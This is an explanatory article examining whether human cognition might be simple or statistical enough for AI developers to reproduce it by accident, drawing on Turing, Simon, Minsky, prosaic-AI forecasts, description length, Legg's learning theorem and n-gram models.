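# Whether human cognition is simple enough to be reproduced by accident in AI systems

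## The argument that human thought might be reproduced without being understood

Human cognition is how people perceive, remember, reason, plan and use language. Psychologists and neuroscientists can explain parts of it in some detail, but nobody can fully explain how a person gets from hearing a question to thinking of the answer. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do the same kinds of work. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers have disagreed about whether they must understand how thinking works before they can build it, or whether they could get there by trial and error, as bakers leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

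Human-level AI, the goal in dispute, is an AI system that performs about as well as people across the range of mental tasks. The definition deliberately leaves out how the system works. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, wrote that when weighing risks and benefits, the main interest is in "what machines can do, not how they do it".

If trial and error could work, human-level AI might even turn up without anyone having meant to build it. The argument for this has no single author, and the people who hold one part of it often reject another. In steps, it runs:

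1. Nobody understands the mechanisms of human thought well.
2. For all anyone knows, those mechanisms are simple, and perhaps statistical.
3. People can hit upon a simple mechanism without understanding it.
4. So there is a real chance that someone will build human-level AI without intending to, or without recognising it.

"Simple" means roughly that a short description would cover the mechanism, and "statistical" that the mechanism works by picking up regularities in past experience.

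People who agree on little else support step 1. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told an interviewer from the Academy of Achievement that people "don't have the slightest idea about how they do reasoning". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common sense, told AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, "We don't have a good theory of learning" (*Conversation with Ernie Davis*, 2019). He added that researchers did not know how to represent the meaning of language either. Because the theory was missing, Davis expected the work to take a long time, and said that human-level performance across the board within 50 years would surprise him. He and the defenders of the argument can both accept step 1, but they disagree about whether builders need the theory. That depends on how the machines acquire their abilities.

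### Networks, training and language models

A neural network is a program made of many small units of arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a separate number, adds up the results and passes on a result. Suppose a single unit sorts email. Its first input is 1 if the message mentions a prize and 0 if it doesn't. Its second is 1 if the sender is in the address book and 0 if not. The unit multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by −1, adds the results, and sends the message to the junk folder if the total is above zero. A stranger's message about a prize scores 2 and goes to junk. A friend's message about a prize scores 1, so it is wrongly sent there too.

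The multipliers, 2 and −1, are the weights. Training adjusts them automatically in response to examples. Each time the unit gets the friend's message wrong, the training procedure might lower both weights by 0.15. After four corrections they are 1.4 and −1.6, values that nobody chose. The friend's message now scores −0.2 and gets through, while the stranger's scores 1.4 and still doesn't. In this toy case anyone can see what the two weights do, but large networks have billions of weights, and their makers cannot work out how the whole network operates just by looking at them.

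A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text, at first through next-token prediction. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict which one comes next. After "She filled the kettle to make some", a model might give "tea" a probability of 60%, "coffee" 20%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. If the original text continued with "tea", training adjusts the network's weights so that "tea" gets a slightly higher probability next time. To produce text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats. Later training scores the model on other things, such as useful answers or correct solutions, but still works by adjusting the weights.

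Predicting the next token well can require a fact, as after "The capital of Kenya is", or a sum or something that does the same job, as after "17 plus 25 makes". Developers write neither into the program. They write a fairly short training procedure, and the weights end up holding whatever produces "Nairobi" and "42". Holden Karnofsky (2016) made the same distinction about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The approach seemed to him conceptually simple, and the resulting models complex. Anyone who calls a mind or a machine simple therefore has to say whether they mean the process that produced it or the result.

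### Turing's child and Simon's ant

The hope that a short program could reproduce human thought predates modern AI. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing considered how to program a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate about sixty people could do the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. As a quicker method, he proposed that programmers imitate a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

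Turing expected to find the right child machine by trial and error rather than by theory. An experimenter would build one, try to teach it, see how well it learned, and then build another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, which is an early form of step 3. He was more careful about step 2 than the notebook image suggests. He only hoped that the child brain contained little mechanism, granted that opinions might differ, and described an alternative child machine that would start with a complete system of logic.

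A present-day language model fits Turing's scheme fairly well, with the untrained network as the child and the text as its schooling. But Turing assumed that the machine would need about as much education as a human child, and developers give language models far more text than any child could hear or read.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who was another of AI's founders, gave a different argument for simplicity. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he described an ant making its way home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, stops, and turns again. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, yet the ant has only a general sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Simon wrote that the complexity of the path is "a complexity in the surface of the beach, not a complexity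 in the ant". An automaton of the same size with a few simple rules, such as trying steep slopes at an angle, might leave much the same track. Simon then made the same claim about people, that as behaving systems they are quite simple, and their behaviour looks complicated mostly because their surroundings are.

Simon qualified this claim in two ways. He limited it to thinking and set aside the rest of the person, "glands and viscera" included, though he believed it held there too. The second qualification narrows the claim much more. Simon counted the great store of information in a person's memory as part of the environment, so a physician's knowledge of medicine belongs to the beach. The ant is only the machinery that searches, compares and stores, and Simon called only this machinery simple. If a language model were divided the same way, most of what its weights hold would belong to the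 beach, and the network's architecture and training procedure would be the ant. Simon's hypothesis could therefore be true even if the contents of an adult mind would take an enormously long description.

Joseph Weizenbaum (1975), the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, objected to this whole approach. He quoted Simon's ant passage as a prime example of how science deliberately distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as a complete account. This criticism has some force against anyone who treats Simon's claim about the ant as a finding. But Simon himself called it an empirical hypothesis, which researchers should test by giving a model a few simple properties and checking whether the behaviour follows. He also said that ants are complex at the level of cells and molecules, but that this detail might not matter for his purposes.

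Neither man based his argument on statistics. The "perhaps statistical" in step 2 owes more to later writers such as the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in *Better Babblers* (2017) that much human talk relies on low-order correlations, meaning regularities that link only a few items, such as which word tends to follow the last two. Minsky spoke for a tradition that opposes all of them. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he argued that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

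### Prosaic AI

By 2016 people were using these old positions to forecast AI progress. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, distinguished what people do, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the underlying algorithms that do it. Many of the people he talked to assumed that each such activity needs its own kind of algorithm, so that AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights. Others suspected that the brain repeatedly uses a small set of algorithms with slight changes, in which case a few general methods might produce large advances in many areas at once. Karnofsky had the impression that neuroscience and AI research were "highly compatible with both possibilities" and with a range of things in between. This is the most defensible version of step 2, because he claimed only that nobody could rule out that the mind is simple.

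Holden Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. The term covers any AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, so it is broader than human-level AI. Open Philanthropy cited this "nontrivial probability" in its case for making AI risk a priority. Karnofsky thought one possible route was deep learning plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar generality.

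In the same year, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the idea of "prosaic" AI. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes him as describing it as AI that can replicate human behaviour without "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. Christiano gave it a better than one in ten chance. His main reason was that over thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that require their makers to understand how to think. He worried that people might finish building such a system knowing little more about minds, or about how to make the system safe, than when they began.

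AI Impacts collected the published arguments on the other side. Some critics held that intelligence depends on innate knowledge that developers have no practical way to build in, and others that training to human level would take more data than anyone could gather. Several argued that known methods can't produce particular abilities, such as causal reasoning, common sense, or combining known parts in new ways. A defender of prosaic AI can reply in each case that human-level performance doesn't need the ability, or that current methods can supply it. The second reply has grown stronger since the list appeared in 2019. The list included open-ended question answering among its examples of tasks that had gone unsolved for decades, and language models now do it every day.

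Christiano and Karnofsky give real support to step 3, but step 4 goes beyond what they claimed. Developers of prosaic AI are trying to build it, and they could succeed, notice at once, and still not know how it works. A result can be an "accident" because developers don't understand it, didn't intend it, or fail to recognise it. The last two kinds need separate arguments about what developers aim at and what they would notice.

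The route through prosaic AI also doesn't depend on the human brain being simple. Muehlhauser pointed out that the design of a human-level system could differ from the brain's as a plane's differs from a bird's. The brain might consist of many specialized mechanisms while a simpler design could do the same work. A simple brain would still help the argument a good deal, because it would prove that at least one simple design exists. But developers would have to find that design and provide the experience that a brain needs before it can do much.

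### From ignorance to probability

"For all anyone knows" in step 2 means that nobody has ruled simplicity out. "A real chance" in step 4 is a claim about probability. The second does not follow from the first alone, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Take two hypotheses: the mechanism of human thought is simple, or it is complex. Suppose someone starts out giving simplicity a probability of 30%. The evidence is that after decades of research nobody understands the mechanism. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, runs:

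odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if simple ÷ chance of the evidence if complex)

If researchers were equally likely not to have found the mechanism of human thought whether it is simple or complex, the fraction would be 1 and the probability that it is simple would stay at 30%. But a simple mechanism should be somewhat easier to find. Suppose the chance that researchers would still not have found it is 50% if it is simple and 95% if it is complex. The odds that it is simple then go from 30:70 to 15:66.5, and the probability falls to about 18%.

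| Starting probability that the mechanism is simple | If ignorance is equally likely either way | If a simple mechanism would be easier to find |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |

Ignorance does not raise the figure in either case. It would do so only if researchers were more likely to miss a simple mechanism than a complex one, which is hard to believe.

Turing gave a reason to prefer the middle column. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict its output for a new number. Even a very small mechanism can therefore be hard to work out from its outputs alone. But neuroscientists can also record from the brain while it works, so the correct answer is probably somewhere between the two columns.

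With no knowledge either way, the fair starting probability that human cognition is simple depends on how one divides up the possibilities. It is 50% if the only two hypotheses are that cognition is simple and that it is complex. With three equally likely hypotheses (one basic process, a few dozen, or many thousands), the simplest gets a third, and a finer division gives it less.

Evidence can raise the probability that the mechanism is simple if we would expect to see that evidence more often when the mechanism is simple. Suppose that a single general method turns out to work for vision, speech and games, and that this is three times as likely if thought rests on a few mechanisms as it is if thought rests on thousands. A probability of 18% would then rise to about 40%. Karnofsky wrote that "I can't prove that the probability is very low" is no argument for the probability being reasonably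 high, and he defended his own estimate of 10% by listing findings that could have gone the other way. For instance, he would have chosen a lower number if his technical advisers had given him a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems.

There is also reason to distrust a high starting figure, because thinking feels easy and so can seem simpler than it is. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) warned that people are "largely unconscious of the complexity of our own thought processes". She cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He argued that perception and movement had evolved over a billion years, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. Mitchell includes Simon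 among those who underestimated this complexity. He held that nothing of interest in cognition happens in under 100 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to recognise one's mother, and in 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Some of Mitchell's claims about the limits of machines are out of date, but the warning about introspection doesn't depend on them. The warning counts against step 2, because thought would seem simple to people if most of it happened outside their awareness. It is a much weaker objection to step 3. People recognise what is in a picture without effort, and early researchers missed how difficult this is. Karnofsky reports that the best entry's error rate in the main image-recognition contest of the 2010s fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The winning teams achieved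 this by training deep networks on labelled pictures, without a full theory of human vision.

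## What it would mean for the mind to be simple

The teams that won the image-recognition contests wrote fairly short training programs and ended up with networks that they could not fully explain. One reader could take this as evidence that vision is simple and another as evidence that it is complicated, because the word "simple" covers at least four different claims about the mind:

- The learning rule is short. A few pages would cover the procedure by which a brain changes with experience.
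- The adult mind has a short description, even with everything it has learned included.
- The mind has few kinds of parts, which it uses over and over.
- A working mind is easy to find. Someone who tries out designs and keeps what works would reach one in a feasible number of attempts.

Any of these can be true while another is false. A novel has few kinds of parts, the eighty or so letters and symbols it is typed in, but nobody can cut its text to a page without losing most of it. A short code can also be harder to find than a long one. A thief who has to guess the code of a six-digit lock needs about half a million attempts on average, but if a lock is faulty and clicks at each correct digit, even a hundred-digit code takes at most a thousand.

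### Description length

"Short" has an exact meaning in mathematics. The description length of a string of symbols x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity or K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a particular computer U print x and then stop:

K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }

Here q stands for a program and |q| for its number of binary digits, or bits. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very small K, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

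K depends somewhat on the choice of computer. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Shane Legg, 2006) explains that switching to another computer changes K by at most a fixed amount, because a program of fixed length can make one computer imitate the other. That amount is negligible compared with a trillion bits, but not compared with a few hundred lines of code. For example, a 200-line Python program runs only on a machine that has Python installed, and Python itself is far longer than 200 lines.

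Anyone who writes a program that prints x has shown that K(x) is no larger than that program's length, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists. Someone who believes that the mind has a short description could therefore in principle settle the matter by producing one, while a sceptic can usually only point out that nobody has.

### A short program and a long model

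Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who writes stripped-down language models for teaching, has shown how little code the method needs. His program *nanoGPT* defines the network in about 300 lines and trains it with about 300 more. It takes about four days on eight specialised chips to reproduce the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Those 600 lines rely on large software libraries, but his *microgpt* (2026) does without them and is only 200 lines long. In his view, those 200 lines contain everything essential to training and running such a model, and any other code only makes the process more efficient.

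The 200 lines train a toy model with 4,192 weights that makes up plausible names. A complete small chatbot, including its training code and web page, takes around 8,000 lines, according to Simon Willison's *nanochat*, a note on another of Karpathy's projects.

Suppose a developer uses 600 lines of this kind to train a model with 200 billion weights. (Spreading the work over thousands of chips would take much more code, but the extra code would be for efficiency in Karpathy's sense.) At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, the program is about 200,000 bits long. At 16 bits a weight, the model is 3.2 trillion bits long, 16 million times as long as the program.

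The comparison is a little unfair, because 3.2 trillion bits is the size of the file, and the description length could be smaller. Someone could reproduce the weights by repeating the training, given the program, the training text and the number that seeded the program's random choices. Suppose the text runs to 2 trillion letters. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the physicist Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, puts the information in English at about one bit per letter. At that rate the description takes about 2 trillion bits, and the program makes up a ten-millionth of it. So the learning rule can be short even though the finished model, as far as anyone knows, needs a very long description.

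The true minimum could be much lower still, since a model doesn't retain all of its training data. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, gave reasons to doubt that the minimum is very low for a system with human abilities. They started by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go players have long tried to write down what makes a good move, and nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing well. A person who can play Go and also recognise a cat should be harder to compress than a Go program.

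Much of what people know is also arbitrary. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which no one could work out from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. They conjecture that the brain resembles a trained network, in that its rules for learning and development are far easier to understand than the result. This is only an analogy, and they allow that real brains may be more orderly than artificial networks.

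### Which of these claims the accident argument needs

The claim about search matters most, because developers who don't understand thought have to find a working system by trying things. They can succeed only if such a system can be found within the number of attempts they can make. It need not be a copy of a human mind. A short learning rule helps a good deal because it leaves developers with few things to get right, but the six-digit lock shows that something short can still be hard to find. The argument doesn't require a short description of the adult mind, provided that the other two trillion bits are available as text, pictures or practice.

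Whether the mind has few kinds of parts matters only if the builders must make each kind themselves. An example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) shows why having to do so would rule out success by accident. In the example, an eye needs five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each is present in 20% of a population. The chance that an individual has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Yudkowsky used this calculation to explain why a whole species tends to share its complex organs. With fifty genes instead of five, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁵. If human-level AI needed fifty separately designed parts and did nothing useful until all were in place, nobody would build it by accident.

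Training avoids this problem to the extent that it resembles the clicking lock. Next-token prediction scores the network at every token, so a small change to the weights that improves the score is worth keeping even while the rest of the network is still poor. Through many such changes, training reaches a set of weights trillions of bits long that nobody could have guessed. This doesn't show that every human ability can be learned through small changes that each improve the score.

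Researchers have often treated these different claims as one. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, proposed a single scale, running from intelligence that follows from simple general principles, as physics does, to intelligence that is a collection of special cases. If intelligence was near the simple end, they expected human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and its makers might understand it well enough to show that it was safe. If it was near the other end, they expected gradual progress and machines whose workings stay hidden. They thought the evidence leaned modestly towards the simple end.

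Language models combine features of both ends of the scale. Their training procedure is general and can be described in a few pages, as at the top, but the trained model is opaque, as at the bottom. The argument that AI could reproduce human cognition by accident depends on this combination. If all of intelligence were intelligible, its builders would probably know what they had built, and if none of it were, they would have little chance of building it.

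### One principle or many tools

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, made one of the boldest claims for simplicity in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). Having seen how much complexity a tiny rule can generate, he had a "strong suspicion" that rather simple rules could carry out most of the core processes of human-like thinking. He studied programs such as a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so eight bits specify the whole rule, yet some of these rules produce patterns that look random.

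Wolfram's examples make this possible but not likely. They rebut the argument that the mind must be complicated because its behaviour is complicated. But a random-looking pattern is very different from a conversation, and someone would still have to find a rule that produces thought among all the rules that don't. Wolfram also held, in a view close to Turing's and Simon's, that the core processes would probably not be enough by themselves, because a system would need a human-like store of experience before people recognised its thinking as like their own.

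Nielsen based his hope on the history of science. Newton's law of gravitation explained planets, comets, stars and even the tides with one small set of principles, which only a foolish optimist would have expected in the sixteenth century. The periodic table and natural selection brought similar order to chemistry and biology. Nielsen concluded that it would be unwise to rule out a simple explanation of intelligence merely because brains look complicated.

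Yet he doubted that anyone would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines, or an easily described network, that implements artificial intelligence. His rough estimate from the genome, that 125 million bits might cover the difference between human and chimpanzee brains, also suggests something much longer. He preferred to act as though a short program existed, because optimists try more things. That is a sensible way to choose a research project, but it gives a forecaster no reason to raise the probability that such a program exists. Karpathy's programs make the doubt about a thousand lines look less justified than it once did, at least if the training text doesn't count towards the total.

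Marvin Minsky rejected the idea that a single principle explains intelligence. In *The Society of Mind*, he described it as the work of a great many "agents", each simple enough to need no intelligence of its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent might look for a block, another grasp it and a third put it in place, while others control when to start and stop. Each agent has a short description, but there are very many kinds. In a later reply to reviewers, which Nielsen quotes, Minsky noted that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei with significantly different architectures, and that many of them are involved in demonstrably different mental activities.

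Nielsen answered that different brain regions could still arise from common principles, much as comets and planets move differently under gravity. This is a fair reply to the anatomical argument, but it shows only that Minsky's conclusion doesn't follow, and neither man had evidence that settled the question.

Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about the dangers of AI, went further than Minsky by arguing that the parts of the mind depend on one another so closely that many of them are useless alone. He compared them to the heart, because removing it stops a human from functioning rather than just slowing them down. He wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed much of AI's record of failure on researchers' "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain all of intelligence. In support, he quoted the evolutionary psychologists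 Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who held that evolution has no special tendency to produce organisms with simple, general designs.

Yudkowsky granted that developers can train neural networks on a wide range of problems, given enough computing power and a smooth enough path to the solution, but he thought that such standalone methods could never substitute for a complete design. The success of language models is strong evidence against this as advice to builders, who got much further with one general method than he expected. It is weaker evidence against his picture of the finished mind, because a trained network may contain many interdependent specialised mechanisms that nobody designed. Yudkowsky's later work with Nate Soares has a different emphasis. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people could understand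 intelligence in principle, but that AI today is closer to alchemy than to chemistry.

Robin Hanson used economics to argue for a view like Minsky's. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he described intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general. Most of the value of tools in the economy comes from specific ones, and he saw no reason for mental tools to differ. He said that organisms and industries improve through lots of little things, although academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence. The best locomotives of each period, for example, improved fairly smoothly, and no single jump made up most of the gain. He also thought that even insects handle many small, messy problems that engineers could not yet solve all together.

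This is consistent with Hanson's other claim, that low-order correlations account for much human talk. A person can chat with simple tools and still need many others to run a farm. Hanson also described evidence that would shift his view, such as a single innovation that greatly improved a system's performance, or an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. Language models may be such an innovation. The same short training procedure now serves for translation, programming and medical questions, which used to be separate fields with separate tools, although Hanson could answer with some merit that language models also depend on years of small improvements in chips, data and training.

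A debate between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker raised a similar point. Pinker objected to treating search, pattern-matching and many other mechanisms as one quantity called "intelligence". In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears of a machine that will play music, order food and do difficult sums, and asks why anyone would bundle such different abilities together. The general-purpose computer did bundle them, so a long list of abilities doesn't require an equally long list of machines, although each ability still needed its own software.

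### Ideal prediction and Legg's theorem

Mathematicians have a definition of perfect learning that is very short indeed. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict the next symbol in any sequence. Consider every possible program, and give a program of length L the weight 2^(−L), so that each extra bit halves its weight. Throw out the programs whose output disagrees with the symbols seen so far, and let the rest vote:

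probability that the next symbol is 1 = weight of surviving programs that print 1 next ÷ weight of surviving programs that print any next symbol

Suppose the data are 010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit them. One has 10 bits and repeats "01" forever, so it predicts that the next bit is 0. The other has 16 bits and prints 010101 followed by only ones. The shorter program has 2^6 = 64 times the weight of the longer, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 64/65, or about 98%.

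Solomonoff induction, as this method is called, quickly learns to predict any sequence that a computer could generate. But no computer can carry it out, because some programs run for ever without printing another symbol, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. Salamon and colleagues point out that general-purpose learners of this sort fit in 100 lines of Python if computing power is infinite. They take this as a sign of some simple structure in intelligence, but grant that it leaves open whether an equally general method could run on a real machine.

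The preference for short programs is an assumption about the world that needs defending. If all sequences were equally likely, half of those starting with 0000 would continue with 0 and half with 1, so every way of guessing would be right half the time. More generally, the "no free lunch" theorems show that a learner does better than chance only where its assumptions suit its surroundings. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that a single bias towards compressible data is enough for success in all interesting fields. This contradicts the common conclusion that every field needs its own expert knowledge built in, which would favour Hanson's many tools.

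Not everyone accepts that bias. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity in Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which averages a system's performance over all environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The objection is serious for a definition meant to be universal, but it matters less here because human-level AI only has to cope with the world people cope with.

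Legg asked whether some method that computers can run might be nearly as short and as general as Solomonoff's. In his set-up a predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next symbol. It learns the sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. He allowed it unlimited time, memory and data, and proved that:

if a predictor p learns every computable sequence with a description length of n or less, then K(p) > n − c

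where c is a fixed number that doesn't depend on n or p. A predictor that can learn every such sequence up to a million bits must itself take about a million bits to describe.

The proof constructs a simple sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats whatever came last. Choosing the opposite of each guess produces 101010..., a simple sequence that this predictor never gets right. The same method works for any predictor p. A program that runs p and flips each guess generates a sequence that p never learns, and this program is only slightly longer than p. The sequence therefore has a description length of at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant. If p learns every sequence with a description length up to n, the sequence it fails on must have a description length above n, so K(p) + c is greater than n. Legg also showed that a predictor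 barely longer than n can learn all the sequences up to n, so the bound is close to exact.

Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) state in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that no learning algorithm people can implement can learn all computable data.

The theorem has limited bearing on the human mind, because it concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity, and nobody thinks people can do that. If human thought is computable, then for each person there is also some sequence they cannot learn to predict. Simple predictors can still learn many complex sequences. For example, the rule "always guess 0" eventually learns a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros.

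Legg also traced the difficulty to sequences that are practically impossible to compute, which are unlikely to matter to anyone. A single predictor of fixed size can learn all the others, meaning every sequence for which, once n is large enough, some program can print the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps. But this predictor works by running all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which comes to more than 10^60 steps for one guess after 100 symbols. Short general learners therefore exist, but Legg's theorem doesn't cover speed or the amount of data, so it remains open whether any of them is fast enough, and learns from little enough data, to be useful.

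Legg also proved a result that gives the accident argument some indirect support. Above a certain n, which he put on the order of 1,000, no consistent set of axioms is enough to prove that a particular predictor learns everything up to n. He inferred that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This resembles Turing's trial-and-error search for a child machine, but again the result applies to predictors more general than a person is known to be.

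### Whether the mind is beyond modelling

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny that any description of the mind, short or long, would be enough to reproduce it. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they argue that engineers could match human intelligence only by emulating the human brain in software, and that this is mathematically impossible because the brain is a complex system. They mean, among other things, that the brain's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and that averaging over time and space loses information about it. They argue that no mathematical model can predict such a system accurately enough, and they compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

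William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist who worked at Smith's university, replied that they had shown something weaker. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes two senses in which mathematicians "cannot" model complex systems fully. They may have no method at present, or there may be a proof that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second, but Rapaport found no proof in their book, only evidence for the first and an appeal to the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

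His other objection is more damaging, because it would hold even if they had a proof. Emulating a brain means reproducing its inner steps, but a machine that simulates a person's behaviour may reach the same results in its own way. AI needs only simulation, which can be imperfect. People drive with incomplete knowledge of the road, miss puns and misjudge emergencies, so a machine that drove, understood puns and handled emergencies about as well as they do would be within the human range. Rapaport likened the book's argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

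Landgrebe and Smith also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Language models now keep up long conversations on almost any subject, so the claim holds only if "appropriately" requires more than most people manage. Rapaport himself expected training on data to fall short unless developers combined it with hand-written rules for common sense and reasoning.

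## What counts as a statistical operation

Step 2 of the argument is that the mechanisms of thought may be simple "and perhaps statistical". "Statistical" is as vague a word as "simple". Counting how often "water" follows "hot" is a statistical operation on anyone's definition, but few people believe that a mind does nothing else. Some writers use the word much more broadly, for any model that learned from data, which would also make a child's long division statistical if the child learned it from worked examples.

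### Correlations of rising order

Robin Hanson offered a scale between these extremes in *Better Babblers*. He treated knowing how to write as knowing how words correlate, and sorted that knowledge by order, meaning the number of preceding words it takes into account. A writer needs to know which words commonly come first on a blank page, then which word best follows the first, then which best follows those two, and so on. The writer can use a weighted combination of the recommendations from different orders.

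Suppose a program has to fill the gap in "my second cup of hot ___", using a small collection of text in which "hot" occurs 100 times. With invented counts, its tables might look like this:

| Words the program looks at | Times they occur | What came next | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 100 | dog 40, water 35, tea 10, air 10, others 5 | dog (40%) |
| of hot | 20 | water 12, tea 4, air 4 | water (60%) |
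| cup of hot | 4 | tea 3, water 1 | tea (75%) |
| second cup of hot | 0 | nothing | none |

Each extra word improves the guess, but the number of cases it is based on falls from 100 to 20 to 4, and then to none. If the program gives weights of 20%, 30% and 50% to the guesses from one, two and three words, the probability of "tea" is 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 75%, or about 46%. The probability of "water" is about 38%.

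Real text also contains only a small fraction of the possible word sequences. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) builds tables from the works of Shakespeare, which contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them distinct. These distinct words can form about 844 million pairs, of which Shakespeare can have used at most about one in a thousand, and about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences. The four-word model mostly copies its source. Its table holds only seven continuations of "It cannot be", and one of the sentences it generated, "It cannot be but so", comes word for word from *King John*.

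Language models predict words better when they use more of the preceding text, but each additional word helps less. Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is effectively choosing between. A model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962. Using one preceding word lowered it to 170, and using two lowered it to 109.

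The tables also become enormous. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, estimated that a table of five-token sequences for a 1.4-trillion-token collection would take up 28 terabytes. They instead indexed the text itself and looked up the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in it. Searching 360 billion tokens, this method predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time, against 29% for a five-token table. It did well at finishing set phrases and long words, and badly at recalling facts, such as whose name comes next. In half of all cases the longest match was six tokens or fewer. Even in a collection of that size, most passages become new within a few words, and a system that can only look up exact sequences can't use them to predict what follows unless it has some way of treating a new phrase as similar to old ones.

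### Babbling

Hanson thought that people can do a surprising amount with low-order correlations. After eighteen years of marking student essays, he believed that the median student learns which words to use, which go together and which combinations sound approving. His evidence was that most students gave the wrong answer to exam questions where familiar associations conflicted with the theory. For instance, an economics student might associate efficient rivals with losses, and so answer that a country cannot gain by trading with one that makes everything more efficiently, although the theory of comparative advantage implies that it can.

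Hanson called talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling". He included most polite conversation, inspirational TED talks, and much of what public intellectuals say about quantum mechanics. He did not think that experts babble about their own subject. Some of their knowledge consists of "deep" structures, which show up in their words only as very high-order correlations.

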